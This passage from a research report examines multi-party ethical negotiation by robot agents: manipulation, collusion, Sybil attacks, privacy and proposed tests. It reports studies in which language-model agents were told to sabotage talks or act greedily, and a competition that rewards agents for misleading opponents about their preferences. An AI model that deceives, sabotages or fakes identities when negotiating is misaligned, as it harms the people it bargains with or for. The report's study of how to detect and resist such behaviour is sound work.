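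A false prohibition turns a mere dislike into a veto. Suppose a mediator removes every lift policy that somebody forbids, then picks from the rest by the Nash product. The numbers are the values to Ann, Ben and Cem, and Ben is always honest:

| | Cem is honest | Cem forbids W and X |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is honest | X: 7, 6, 4 | Y: 5, 5, 5 |
| Ann forbids X and Y | W: 10, 10, 1 | No policy left: 0, 0, 0 |

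Ann and Cem each gain by lying if the other is honest, but everyone loses if both lie. Whoever registers a prohibition first has the advantage, because the other then does better by staying honest.

People can also fake a preference so that they can give it up as a concession. The Automated Negotiation League (2026), part of the annual competition for negotiating agents, rewards agents in two-party negotiations for misleading each other about their preferences. In the organisers' example, Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. Anna pretends to love bananas, appears to sacrifice them to Bart, and takes all the cherries and apples. Without the lie, they would have shared the apples. A similar trick might work well in a moral dispute, where a sacrifice by the other side can make a deal less offensive.

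### Exaggerating under a sum of scores

Suppose the mediator instead adds up the users' scores from 0 to 10. Cem honestly scores W, X and Y at 1, 4 and 5. He can change the winner by scoring W at 0 and X at 10, and Ann can change it back by scoring X and Y at 0:

| Policy | Everyone is honest | Cem exaggerates | Cem and Ann exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | **21** | 20 | **20** |
| X | 17 | **23** | 16 |
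| Y | 15 | 15 | 10 |

Cem cannot stop W from winning, because Ann and Ben give it 20 points between them and he cannot raise X above 16 or Y above 15. Summing the points now gives the same result as a majority vote.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a similar pattern in a proposal for self-driving cars that describes each person's moral preferences as a set of numbers and averages them across the population. They analysed a simplified population with a majority and a minority, each of which agreed internally. Even when everyone was honest, the minority won less than its proportional share of the disputed cases. When the groups reported strategically, there was not always a pair of reports that neither group would want to change. Whenever there was, the majority won every disputed case.

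A single exaggeration matters less in a larger group. On this scale, a user can add at most 10 points to the lead of a preferred policy. This can overturn a difference in average scores of up to about 3.3 points among three users, but only about 0.33 points among 30. A false prohibition has the same effect in a group of any size, and larger groups are more likely to contain one. If each user has an independent 5% chance of inventing a prohibition, the chance that at least one does is 14% among three users and 64% among 20.

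### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Changing the voting rule cannot remove every opportunity to gain by lying. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved what is now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that choose one outcome from the users' rankings, allow every possible ranking and do not use chance. If at least three outcomes can win, any such rule is either:

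- dictatorial, meaning that there is one user whose favourite among the possible outcomes always wins; or
- manipulable, meaning that for some combination of honest rankings, a user can get an outcome they prefer by submitting a false one.

For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cem have their original cyclic preferences, and the rule settles cycles by order of arrival. Ben arrived first, so he wins. Ann's true ranking is Cem's claim first, her own second and Ben's last. If she reports her own claim as first instead, it beats both of the others and the cycle disappears. She then gets her second choice instead of her last.

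Gibbard's theorem covers negotiation protocols because it applies to any procedure in which the outcome depends on what people do. If a deterministic protocol has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, at least one user will, for some preferences, have no strategy that is best whatever the others do.

The theorem does not show that users will lie or that the results will be bad. Lying may help only in rare cases, and a user often needs to know the others' preferences to find a lie that works. With only two possible outcomes, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Honesty can also be safe when preferences are single-peaked. If three users' favourite waiting times for a lift are 0, 1 and 5 minutes and the rule picks the middle one, the user who wants 5 gains nothing by asking for 10. But the theorem is about preferences, so a rule that makes honest rankings safe may still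 reward a user who falsely claims to be injured.

Letting chance play a part in the choice helps only a little. Gibbard (1977) showed in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that if nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking and the outcome is always Pareto optimal, the rule must amount to drawing one user at random and following that user's ranking. If Ann, Ben and Cem were equally likely to be drawn, W would win two times in three, Y would win one time in three, and X, everybody's second choice, would never win.

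### Payments and budgets of points

In mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write such rules, the usual remedy is to charge users for the effect of their reports on others. Suppose each point in the lift example is worth €1 to everyone. When Cem's exaggeration changes the winner from W to X, the combined score of Ann and Ben falls from 20 to 13, so Cem pays €7. X is worth only €3 more to him than W, so he would have done better to report honestly and pay nothing.

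Using payments to discourage misreporting requires users to put a price on their convictions, a taboo trade-off that many people find offensive. Payments also favour the rich, who can afford to press a mild opinion against a poorer person's deep conviction. The operator cannot simply return the money, because refunds that depend on users' reports can create new reasons to lie.

Payments are easier to defend when people disagree mainly about convenience, since someone who has to wait may be happy with a voucher. A penalty for a proven lie also does not assign a monetary value to anyone's beliefs. If a false emergency saves four minutes and a hospital checks one claim in 20, the penalty must be worth more than 80 minutes for lying to be a net loss on average. The penalty could be lower priority on later visits. Such penalties work for false conditions but not for false grades, which the hospital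 cannot check.

A budget of points is one substitute for money. Each resident of a building could get 100 points a month to divide among all the building's disputes. A resident who puts many points on one dispute has fewer for the rest, so nobody can exaggerate how much they care about every dispute.

Residents can still spend their points strategically. Suppose Ann would honestly put 60 points on the lift and 40 on keeping robots quiet at night. If she expects her neighbours to win the vote on noise without her, she should put all 100 on the lift. Budgets also suit some people better than others. A resident who is often ill may run out of points, so emergencies would have to be exempt. Strangers at an airport have no later disputes to save points for.

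A designer could ration prohibitions in the same way, with perhaps three vetoes per user each year. A false veto would then leave the user with fewer for sincere objections, but a user with four sincere prohibitions would have to give one up.

### Collusion and duplicate identities

With three or more parties, two can agree in advance to work against a third. If Ann and Ben always vote for each other's claims under majority rule, Cem goes last every time, however urgent his need. Some protocols let some members of a group make a deal openly, but Ann and Ben are misreporting their views, and Cem may never find out.

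Collusion can also defeat the payments. Suppose Dora joins the group and has the same honest scores as Cem. With honest reports, W would win with 22 points, against 21 for X and 20 for Y. Cem and Dora instead agree to score Y at 10 and the other policies at 0, so Y wins by 30 points to 20. If either had stayed out, Y would still have tied with W. Neither report alone lowers the others' total reported score, so neither Cem nor Dora pays. They each gain 4 points, while Ann and Ben each lose 5.

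Dora need not exist. If Cem can register under two names, he can do all this alone. Security researchers call the use of fake identities a Sybil attack. It can work even if Cem gives honest scores under every name:

| Names Cem uses | Sum | Nash product | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | X | X | Y |
| 2 | W | X | X | Y |
| 3 | X and Y tie | Y | X | Y |
| 4 | Y | Y | X | Y |

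Extra names do not affect the last two rules, because these depend only on the smallest share or gain, which copying Cem does not change. However, both rules can reward users for claiming to be worse off than they are. Under maximin, if Ann claimed that Y was worth 3 to her instead of 5, the rule would pick X, which is worth 7 to her.

Fake users are easier to create in an online vote on a building's policies than at a lift, where a robot has to turn up with a passenger. The vote's operator could check identities, but only by collecting more personal data.

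### Games with a hostile participant

Researchers have tested the effect of hostile participants with language models, though not in ethical disputes. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi and colleagues told some agents in their six-party games to be greedy or to sabotage the talks. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the tests with two other models, playing 20 games in each setting. A game counted as a success if the final deal met the minimums of at least five parties, including the two with a veto:

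| Behaviour | GPT-4, original study | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| The leading party is greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| One party sabotages the talks | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| One party sabotages the talks and targets another | 58% | 70% | 85% |

These are older models, and 20 games is too few to measure small differences. In all three, the greedy leader did more damage than a saboteur. The leader had a veto and made the final proposal, whereas the saboteur could not block a deal alone, so an agent's formal powers may matter more than its hostility.

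A high success rate can also hide harm to one party. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that a party scored lower when a saboteur targeted it than when the saboteur had no particular target, even though the group could still reach a deal.

In the five-party games of Sarker and colleagues, agents with trust scores accepted the saboteur's proposals in 15% to 28% of votes and honest parties' proposals in 48% to 60%. When agents chose their own criteria and had advice on using the scores, they gave a saboteur played by Gemini the lowest score in at least 96.6% of assessments, but a saboteur played by Grok received it in as few as 89.2%. Trust scores also depend on stable identities, because a saboteur that could register under a new name would start again with a clean record.

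### What each offer reveals

Honest users face a different risk, because the facts that support their claims are often private. In the RobEthiChor tests, a fictional user, Alice, has an injured leg and has recently learned that she is pregnant. At the airport she grades pregnancy at 4 and injury at 2. A robot first discloses the conditions its user grades highest, so Alice's robot would reveal her pregnancy before her injury, which a stranger might be able to see anyway.

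About a quarter of the test runs ended in failed negotiations. These reveal the most, because both robots disclose every condition that their users allow before they give up.

The robots never exchange profiles, but their replies give clues about what the profiles contain. When Alice's robot rejects a claim based on age and accepts one based on age and an emergency, Bob's robot learns something about her priorities. Somebody could exploit this by sending a robot with made-up conditions to find out what other people believe.

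With an open protocol, each condition a robot reveals is disclosed to every other robot. If two robots reveal eight conditions each, the most any test persona had, they make 16 disclosures. If ten robots do so, they make 720, because each condition reaches nine others.

People may also share more when they can negotiate. Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty*, had people decide which data on their phones to share with a service provider. They gave permission more than 2.5 times as often when they could negotiate as when they had to take or leave the provider's terms. They regretted the same percentage of these decisions in both cases, so they regretted more disclosures in total. The two parties negotiated over the data itself, so the effect may differ when data serves as evidence for a claim.

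### Ways to protect the data

RobEthiChor protects users' profiles by having each robot evaluate offers locally. Reichert and colleagues designed a single robot that acts as a trusted mediator, holding both users' data separately and deleting each user's data once it is no longer needed. Memon and colleagues also mention secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another, and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data.

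| Method | What other users can learn | Who sees all the data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local evaluation | Disclosed conditions and clues about grades | Nobody | 0.67 seconds on average for two robots |
| Trusted mediator | The result | The mediator | 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for two users, and the need to trust the operator |
| Secure computation | The result and anything they can work out from it | Nobody, unless enough users pool their data | More messages and calculation; no timings for ethical negotiation |

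A simple form of secure computation can add up scores. Ann, Ben and Cem score policy W at 10, 10 and 1. Each splits their score into three random-looking parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. They use only the last two digits of every sum, so Ann's parts can be 37, 52 and 21, which add up to 110 and count as 10.

| | Part held by Ann | Part held by Ben | Part held by Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
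| Ann's score (10) | 37 | 52 | 21 |
| Ben's score (10) | 64 | 5 | 41 |
| Cem's score (1) | 18 | 73 | 10 |
| Subtotal | 19 | 30 | 72 |

Each user announces the subtotal of the parts they hold. The subtotals add up to 121, which counts as 21, the correct total, and nobody has shown anyone their score. This takes 2n(n − 1) messages for n users, or 12 for three and 180 for ten. RobEthiChor's acceptance rule would take more work to calculate in secret, because the robots would have to compare two totals without revealing either.

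Collusion can also expose a user's score. Ann and Ben can pool their scores, subtract their combined 20 from the total of 21, and learn that Cem gave W a 1. In a group of ten, nine users would have to collude to learn the tenth's score. With only two users, each can work out the other's score from the total, so this method protects larger groups better.

None of these methods makes users honest, and secrecy can make lies harder to detect. If Cem invents an emergency, secure computation hides the false claim just as it would hide a true one. An airline could issue a digitally signed statement that a passenger's flight is about to board, and a robot could check it without learning the passenger's name or destination. But no outside authority could certify how strongly the passenger believes that injured people should go first.

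## What tests of scalability and effectiveness must measure

Memon and colleagues want to test their approach with more than two parties to judge its scalability and effectiveness. A system is scalable if it still works without using too many resources when the problem grows, and effective if it produces the intended results. A test has to measure both together, because a method can be scalable without being effective. Drawing lots, for example, is almost as quick for 50 people as for three, but it ignores everyone's ethical preferences.

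### Four ways for the problem to grow

A negotiation can grow in at least four ways: more parties, more issues, larger ethical profiles or more conflict between the users. The RobEthiChor tests varied the size of the profiles and the number of active conditions. On an external computer, Memon and colleagues ran 2,500 negotiations, all between two parties, with up to 300 dispositions, and 62.3% took less than three seconds.

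The number of parties affects time in a different way. If every pair negotiates separately, n users need n(n − 1)/2 negotiations. The robots could save time by negotiating in parallel, with each robot talking to one other at a time. At the average of 0.67 seconds per negotiation, the totals would be:

| Users | Negotiations | Time, one after another | Time, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
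| 5 | 10 | 7 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 45 | 30 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 20 | 190 | 2 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 50 | 1,225 | 14 minutes | 33 seconds |

Thirty seconds is a long time to hold a lift, but six may be acceptable. These figures assume that the wireless network does not slow down as more robots use it, and they exclude the time needed to combine the results. Checking either point requires a test with more than two robots.

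The number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of issues. Five issues with four options each give 1,024 outcomes, and ten give more than a million. Conflict is harder to measure, but the number of outcomes that everyone can accept is a more useful measure than how often two users rank a pair of options differently. The rate of disagreement tends to fall as a group grows, because two users can disagree about every pair of options, but among three, at least two must agree about any given pair. Sarker and colleagues controlled the number of acceptable outcomes when they designed their five-party games. In the version with two hard bargainers, each scenario had 8 to 10 deals, out of 1,024, that all four honest parties could accept.

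The four dimensions can also interact, so tests need to vary more than one at a time. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates games in which researchers set the number of players and goals, how far the players' interests coincide, how many commitments each goal requires, and whether a partly finished goal has any value. In the games tested, players knew each other's preferences and made binding deals in pairs, one after another. No negotiating method tested was best in every kind of game.

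Benac and colleagues conclude that results are comparable only when the protocol and the players' information stay the same. A claim that an ethical negotiator scales would need a similar qualification, because the negotiator might work well for ten users who mostly agree but badly for four who don't.

### What an agreement rate misses

An agent can get a high agreement rate by accepting every offer. In the five-party games, the model that agreed most often also accepted many deals that were worse for its own side than no deal.

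A test that counts every unanimous agreement as a success can miss unfair treatment. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people divided 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than the others. Most of the gap came from smaller shares in the deals they joined, and 29% came from being left out of deals. Even when all three players agreed, those labelled as human earned about £0.12 more per round than those labelled as AI.

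The gap was similar whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person. Users who send an agent to bargain with people might therefore get less than if they bargained themselves, at least when the dispute is about money.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues list the usual measures of success in automated negotiation. They include the agents' average and joint utility, the distance from the Pareto optimal outcomes and from the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, resistance to exploitation, and the time taken. Ethical disputes need some of these and several others:

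| Measure | What researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | How often the outcome is not Pareto optimal |
| Fairness | Each user's gain as a share of their best possible gain, and whether some kinds of user regularly get less |
| Worst-off party | The smallest of these shares in each session, and each user's average over many sessions |
| Breached prohibitions | How often the result is something that a user forbade, with agreements and defaults counted separately |
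| Speaking order | How often the outcome changes when the agents take turns in a different order |
| Resistance to lies | The most that one user, or two in collusion, can gain by misreporting, and what the others lose |
| Endorsement | How many users accept the outcome once they have seen everybody's claims |

Tests must report two figures for the worst-off party, its loss from a single decision and its total loss over time, because small losses add up. Someone who loses one vote about a lift has lost only a minute, but has a serious complaint after losing every vote for a year.

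Speaking order made no difference in the tests of RobEthiChor, where only two orders were possible. Three agents can speak in six orders and five in 120. Ten agents can speak in about 3.6 million orders, so researchers would have to test a random sample.

Resistance to lies is the hardest of these to measure, because a test may miss the most profitable lie. With four dispositions graded from 1 to 5, a computer can try all 625 possible profiles, but with 17 dispositions there are about 763 billion. Researchers could write a program that searches for profitable lies, or pay people to find them, but neither method can prove that no better lie exists.

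Tests should not combine all the measures into one score, because a high average gain could then make up for a breached prohibition, which is a trade the user has ruled out.

### No answer key for larger groups

Memon and colleagues could write an answer key for RobEthiChor by hand because the acceptance rule gives one answer for each pair of their ten personas. With two users, a tester can set aside whether the rule is a good one.

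With three users, the tester has to choose a rule for combining their preferences before writing the answer key. For the lift policies W, X and Y, the utilitarian sum picks W, the Nash product picks X and maximin picks Y. Marking X as correct therefore assumes that the Nash product is the right rule, and a second researcher might disagree without either of them having made a mistake. The amount of work also grows, since ten personas form 45 pairs but 120 groups of three and 252 groups of five.

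A partial answer key is still possible, because some results are wrong under any reasonable rule. When Ann, Ben and Cem negotiated over six possible orders for the lift, only ACB and CAB were better than the default for all three, and neither was better than the other for everyone. A fair answer key for a system that requires unanimity would accept both and mark the other four as errors.

Researchers can also compare a system's results across related cases. If two users swap names and nothing else changes, their results should swap as well. If everybody comes to see Ann's claim as stronger, Ann should not end up further back in the queue. These checks don't require a correct answer for any single case, but testers must choose them carefully. Arrow's theorem shows that some sets of reasonable-looking requirements cannot all hold at once, so a system could fail a badly chosen set simply because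 no system can satisfy it.

The remaining disagreement is about values, which a test can only show, not settle. A test could report how close a system comes to the best result under each rule separately, so that readers can decide which rule matters to them.

### The competition for negotiating agents

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) is the field's closest equivalent to a shared test. It has run every year since 2010, and in four of those years its main challenge had three agents negotiating at once.

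The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) first included three-party negotiations in 2015. *The Sixth Automated Negotiating Agents Competition ANAC 2015* explains that each agent had to reach an agreement with two opponents at the same time, using stacked alternating offers. The organisers chose the finalists from 24 entries based on both each agent's own utility and the Nash product. Three-party negotiations continued until 2018, when the agents had no information about one another's preferences or strategies and faced a real-time deadline (ANAC, 2018).

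The main league then went back to two-party talks. In 2025, agents in ANAC negotiated with several opponents, but only one at a time, and were scored on the combination of deals they made.

The 2026 challenge was to mislead the opponent. Under the rules of the Automated Negotiation League, the score of agent A for an outcome o was

(u(o) − r) / (max u − r) + τ_A / (τ_A + τ_B).

The first part of an agent's score is its gain over its reservation value r, as a share of the largest gain it could have made. The second is its share of one extra point, which is worth as much as the best possible deal. The point is divided in proportion to each agent's τ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agent has guessed the order in which its opponent ranks the outcomes. If A's τ is 0.9 and B's is 0.6, A gets 0.6 of the point and B gets 0.4. An agent can therefore do better by hiding its own preferences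 or by working out those its opponent is hiding.

A designer of ethical robots would want to prevent this behaviour. The winning programs could still be useful as hostile opponents in a test, but somebody would first have to adapt them to negotiations among three or more parties.

ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) still carries the summary "Two agents, one deal", although the organisers had not published the rules for 2027 by late 2026. ANAC (2026) also announces a new league for 2027 in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team with a third party, so there are three participants but only two sides.

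### Whether the scenarios are too easy

MiCRO's success has cast doubt on ANAC's three-party scenarios as well as its two-party ones. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues used ten three-party scenarios from 2015, on subjects such as a dinner, a holiday and buying a car. They call for harder, less predictable scenarios and for tests in which some agents collude.

Harder scenarios would help separate good strategies from mediocre ones. They would not necessarily test ethical negotiation better, because a dispute with only a few possible outcomes, such as how to order a queue of three people, can still be hard to settle.

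ANAC's agents typically have fixed utility functions, so many of the difficulties of ethical disputes cannot arise. A suitable set of scenarios would need:

- ethical profiles from real people, including people who disagree strongly
- prohibitions, and options that a person cannot rank
- exact ties, Condorcet cycles and disputes in which no outcome suits everyone
- several versions of each dispute with different defaults
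- bystanders who have a view but no place in the queue
- some false claims, with a record of the truth
- people's reactions to the offers, as well as to the result

Test organisers should keep some scenarios secret until the end. Otherwise, designers could adjust their agents to the published scenarios, and a good score would be weak evidence that the agents can handle new disputes.

### How stable moral preferences are

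These tests depend on knowing what users believe, and people do not always give the same answer to the same question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some cases came up repeatedly, with the patients and their details in a different order.

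In the larger of two studies, people were at least 99% consistent on cases where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial cases, they departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of 52 participants were perfectly consistent. People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to be the main reason for the inconsistency. They were also less consistent when their other answers suggested that they gave the two patients in a case similar priority.

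Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that answers changed 6% to 20% of the time on average. They also trained models to predict each person's choices. The models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted most than for the most stable group.

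An agent is therefore most likely to misrepresent its user in close cases, where a negotiation could also go either way. The problem grows with the number of parties. Suppose each user has an independent 15% chance of giving an unusual answer to a hard question on the day the agent asks. The chance that at least one agent starts with an unusual answer is 28% for two users, 39% for three and 80% for ten. A single unusual answer will not always change the result, but a test could measure how often it does.

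Instability also limits how often any agent can match a person's answers. If somebody gives their usual answer 85% of the time, an agent that has learned that answer will still match only 85% of what they say. Researchers who don't ask the same question twice may mistake the other 15% for errors by the agent.

It is less clear what the agent should do when its user's answers change. The user may have been tired, or may have reconsidered and reached a better view. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone don't show which happened, and suggest also asking people for their reasons. Their participants were choosing between hypothetical patients. The 1-to-5 grades of general dispositions that RobEthiChor requires could be more or less stable than those choices.

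*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) argues that combined preferences cannot represent a group's members if the models of those members are inaccurate. It suggests borrowing from citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discuss a policy until they reach a shared position. A hospital could use such an assembly to choose its default rule, but not to settle each dispute at the lift.

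### Whether people accept a compromise made for them

An agent could represent its user accurately and still reach a compromise that the user rejects. Some evidence exists on how people feel about letting AI bargain for them, though it comes from a trading game. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model: an advisor that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate that acted without asking.

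| Kind of help | Share of people who would choose it again | Change in the group's gains compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.01 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.03 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.08 |
| None | 21% | |

Gains are expressed as a fraction of the most a group could have earned, and people without AI reached 0.54. Only the delegate's effect looked statistically significant (p = 0.033), but it no longer did after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The preference for the advisor was much clearer. Many people who chose the advisor or refused all help mentioned trust and control.

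RobEthiChor's robots act as delegates, which is the kind of help fewer people wanted. A robot could instead propose a compromise and let its user refuse it. With ten users, however, an agreement may have to wait for ten replies, and any refusal could make it fail.

People may be even more reluctant when the question is moral. In an experiment with 302 people, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that participants considered AI more acceptable for checking whether others follow moral rules than for making moral decisions. They often said that moral decisions need a human, but also that an AI has no selfish motive to relax the rules. On this evidence, people might accept a robot that enforces a hospital's queueing policy more readily than one that negotiates over its user's ethical beliefs.

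Research on moral conviction suggests the same. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* lists an unwillingness to compromise among the consequences of such conviction. *The Interaction of Economic Rewards and Moral Convictions* cites findings that people with strong convictions cooperate less with those who disagree, and that the views of a majority are less likely to sway them. If so, telling a user that two of the three people at the lift voted the other way may do little to help that user accept the result.

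A fair procedure might not be enough either. In experiments about policing, *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* found that people's willingness to comply depended more on whether they morally agreed with the punished act than on the authority's reputation for fair procedure. This may be because the experiments varied moral agreement more strongly than reputation. The finding also may not apply to waiting for a lift, which is very different from being arrested.

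No participant in these experiments had to live with a compromise that an agent had made over their own ethical beliefs. This is the most important thing for a new experiment to test.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The experiment could have two parts: a large simulation to measure scalability, and a smaller study with people to measure acceptance.

For the simulation, researchers would collect ethical profiles, conditions and prohibitions from about 2,000 people and draw groups from them at random. Each group decides who uses a lift first. In the larger versions it also settles up to four further issues with four options each, such as how long the lift should wait for a patient who is on the way. Ten users and five issues give 2,560 possible outcomes, few enough for a computer to check every one. The researchers would vary all four dimensions:

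| Dimension | Levels |
|---|---|
| Parties | 2, 3, 5 and 10 |
| Issues | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Dispositions in each profile | 10, 25 and 50 |
| Outcomes that suit everyone | none, one and several |

This makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. The version with two parties and one issue allows comparison with the existing robots, and the disputes with no acceptable outcome would reveal agents that agree when they should refuse.

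Each negotiating system would face the same groups as four simpler methods:

- **First come, first served** shows whether negotiating is better than leaving the default in place.
- **A lottery** shows whether the system makes any use of what people believe.
- **A vote** shows whether exchanging offers adds anything to counting opinions.
- **A central optimiser**, which sees every profile, shows the best possible result. It has to run once for each bargaining rule.

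Whether a system beats a random choice can depend on the measure used. Suppose it picks X from the three lift policies. X has a total gain of 17, which is lower than the average of 17.7 for a random choice between W, X and Y. But the smallest gain under X is 4, which is higher than the random choice's average of 3.3. Researchers should therefore say beforehand which measures they will use.

The number of sessions depends on how precise the answer must be. For a percentage near 50%, with 95% confidence and a margin of error e, the number is 1.96² × 0.25 / e². A margin of 3 percentage points therefore needs about 1,070 sessions:

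| Margin of error | Independent sessions | People, in groups of 3 | People, in groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 291 | 970 |
| 5 points | 385 | 1,155 | 3,850 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 3,204 | 10,680 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 28,812 | 96,040 |

Running 1,070 sessions for each of the 108 combinations would take 115,560 sessions, which a single computer could finish in about 32 hours at one second per session. For comparison, one tournament in the 2026 negotiation league involved 25,600 negotiations. The margin of error would apply only to groups drawn from those 2,000 people, who may not resemble the visitors to a particular hospital.

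The sessions must also be independent, which is easy to get wrong with real people. If 107 groups each play ten sessions, the total is again 1,070, but sessions from the same group tend to resemble each other. If the correlation within each group is 0.3, the 1,070 sessions provide about as much information as 289 independent ones, and the margin of error is nearly 6 points.

The study with people would use groups of three and something each member really wants, such as being the first to finish a paid session and leave. Participants would grade their dispositions twice, a week apart, so researchers could see how often the second set of grades would have changed the outcome. Some would drop out during that week. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 404 of the 1,410 people who began gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

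Before learning the result, each participant would say who should go first. Afterwards, they would see everyone's claims and say whether they accept the decision and would let the agent decide again. Winners will probably be satisfied with almost any method, so those who went last would give the most informative answers. A person could announce half of the decisions, to separate dislike of the outcome from dislike of the machine. Comparing a negotiating system with all four alternatives, with a margin of error of 5 points for each method, would take 1,925 groups, or 5,775 people, about two and a half times as many people as Godazgar and colleagues had.

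The researchers should publish in advance which results would count as failure. Reasonable limits for a system that requires unanimity might be:

1. Any agreement on an outcome that a user has forbidden.
2. Any agreement in a dispute where no outcome suits everyone.
3. A different outcome in more than 5% of cases when only the speaking order changes.
4. A wait of more than five seconds in over 5% of negotiations with ten users.
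5. An average gain from the best lie found of more than a tenth of the liar's best possible gain.
6. No improvement on a simple vote, either for the worst-off user or in acceptance among people who went last.

The first two limits are strict because a single violation shows that the safeguard does not work. Even if no forbidden agreement occurs in 1,070 sessions, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The other limits are matters of judgement, and a hospital might set them differently from a car park.

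About five of the 108 combinations would fall outside their margins by chance alone, so a surprising result in any one combination would need a second test with new groups before anyone relied on it. The timings would also need a check on real robots, because a simulation on one computer does not include the delays caused by ten robots sharing a wireless network.
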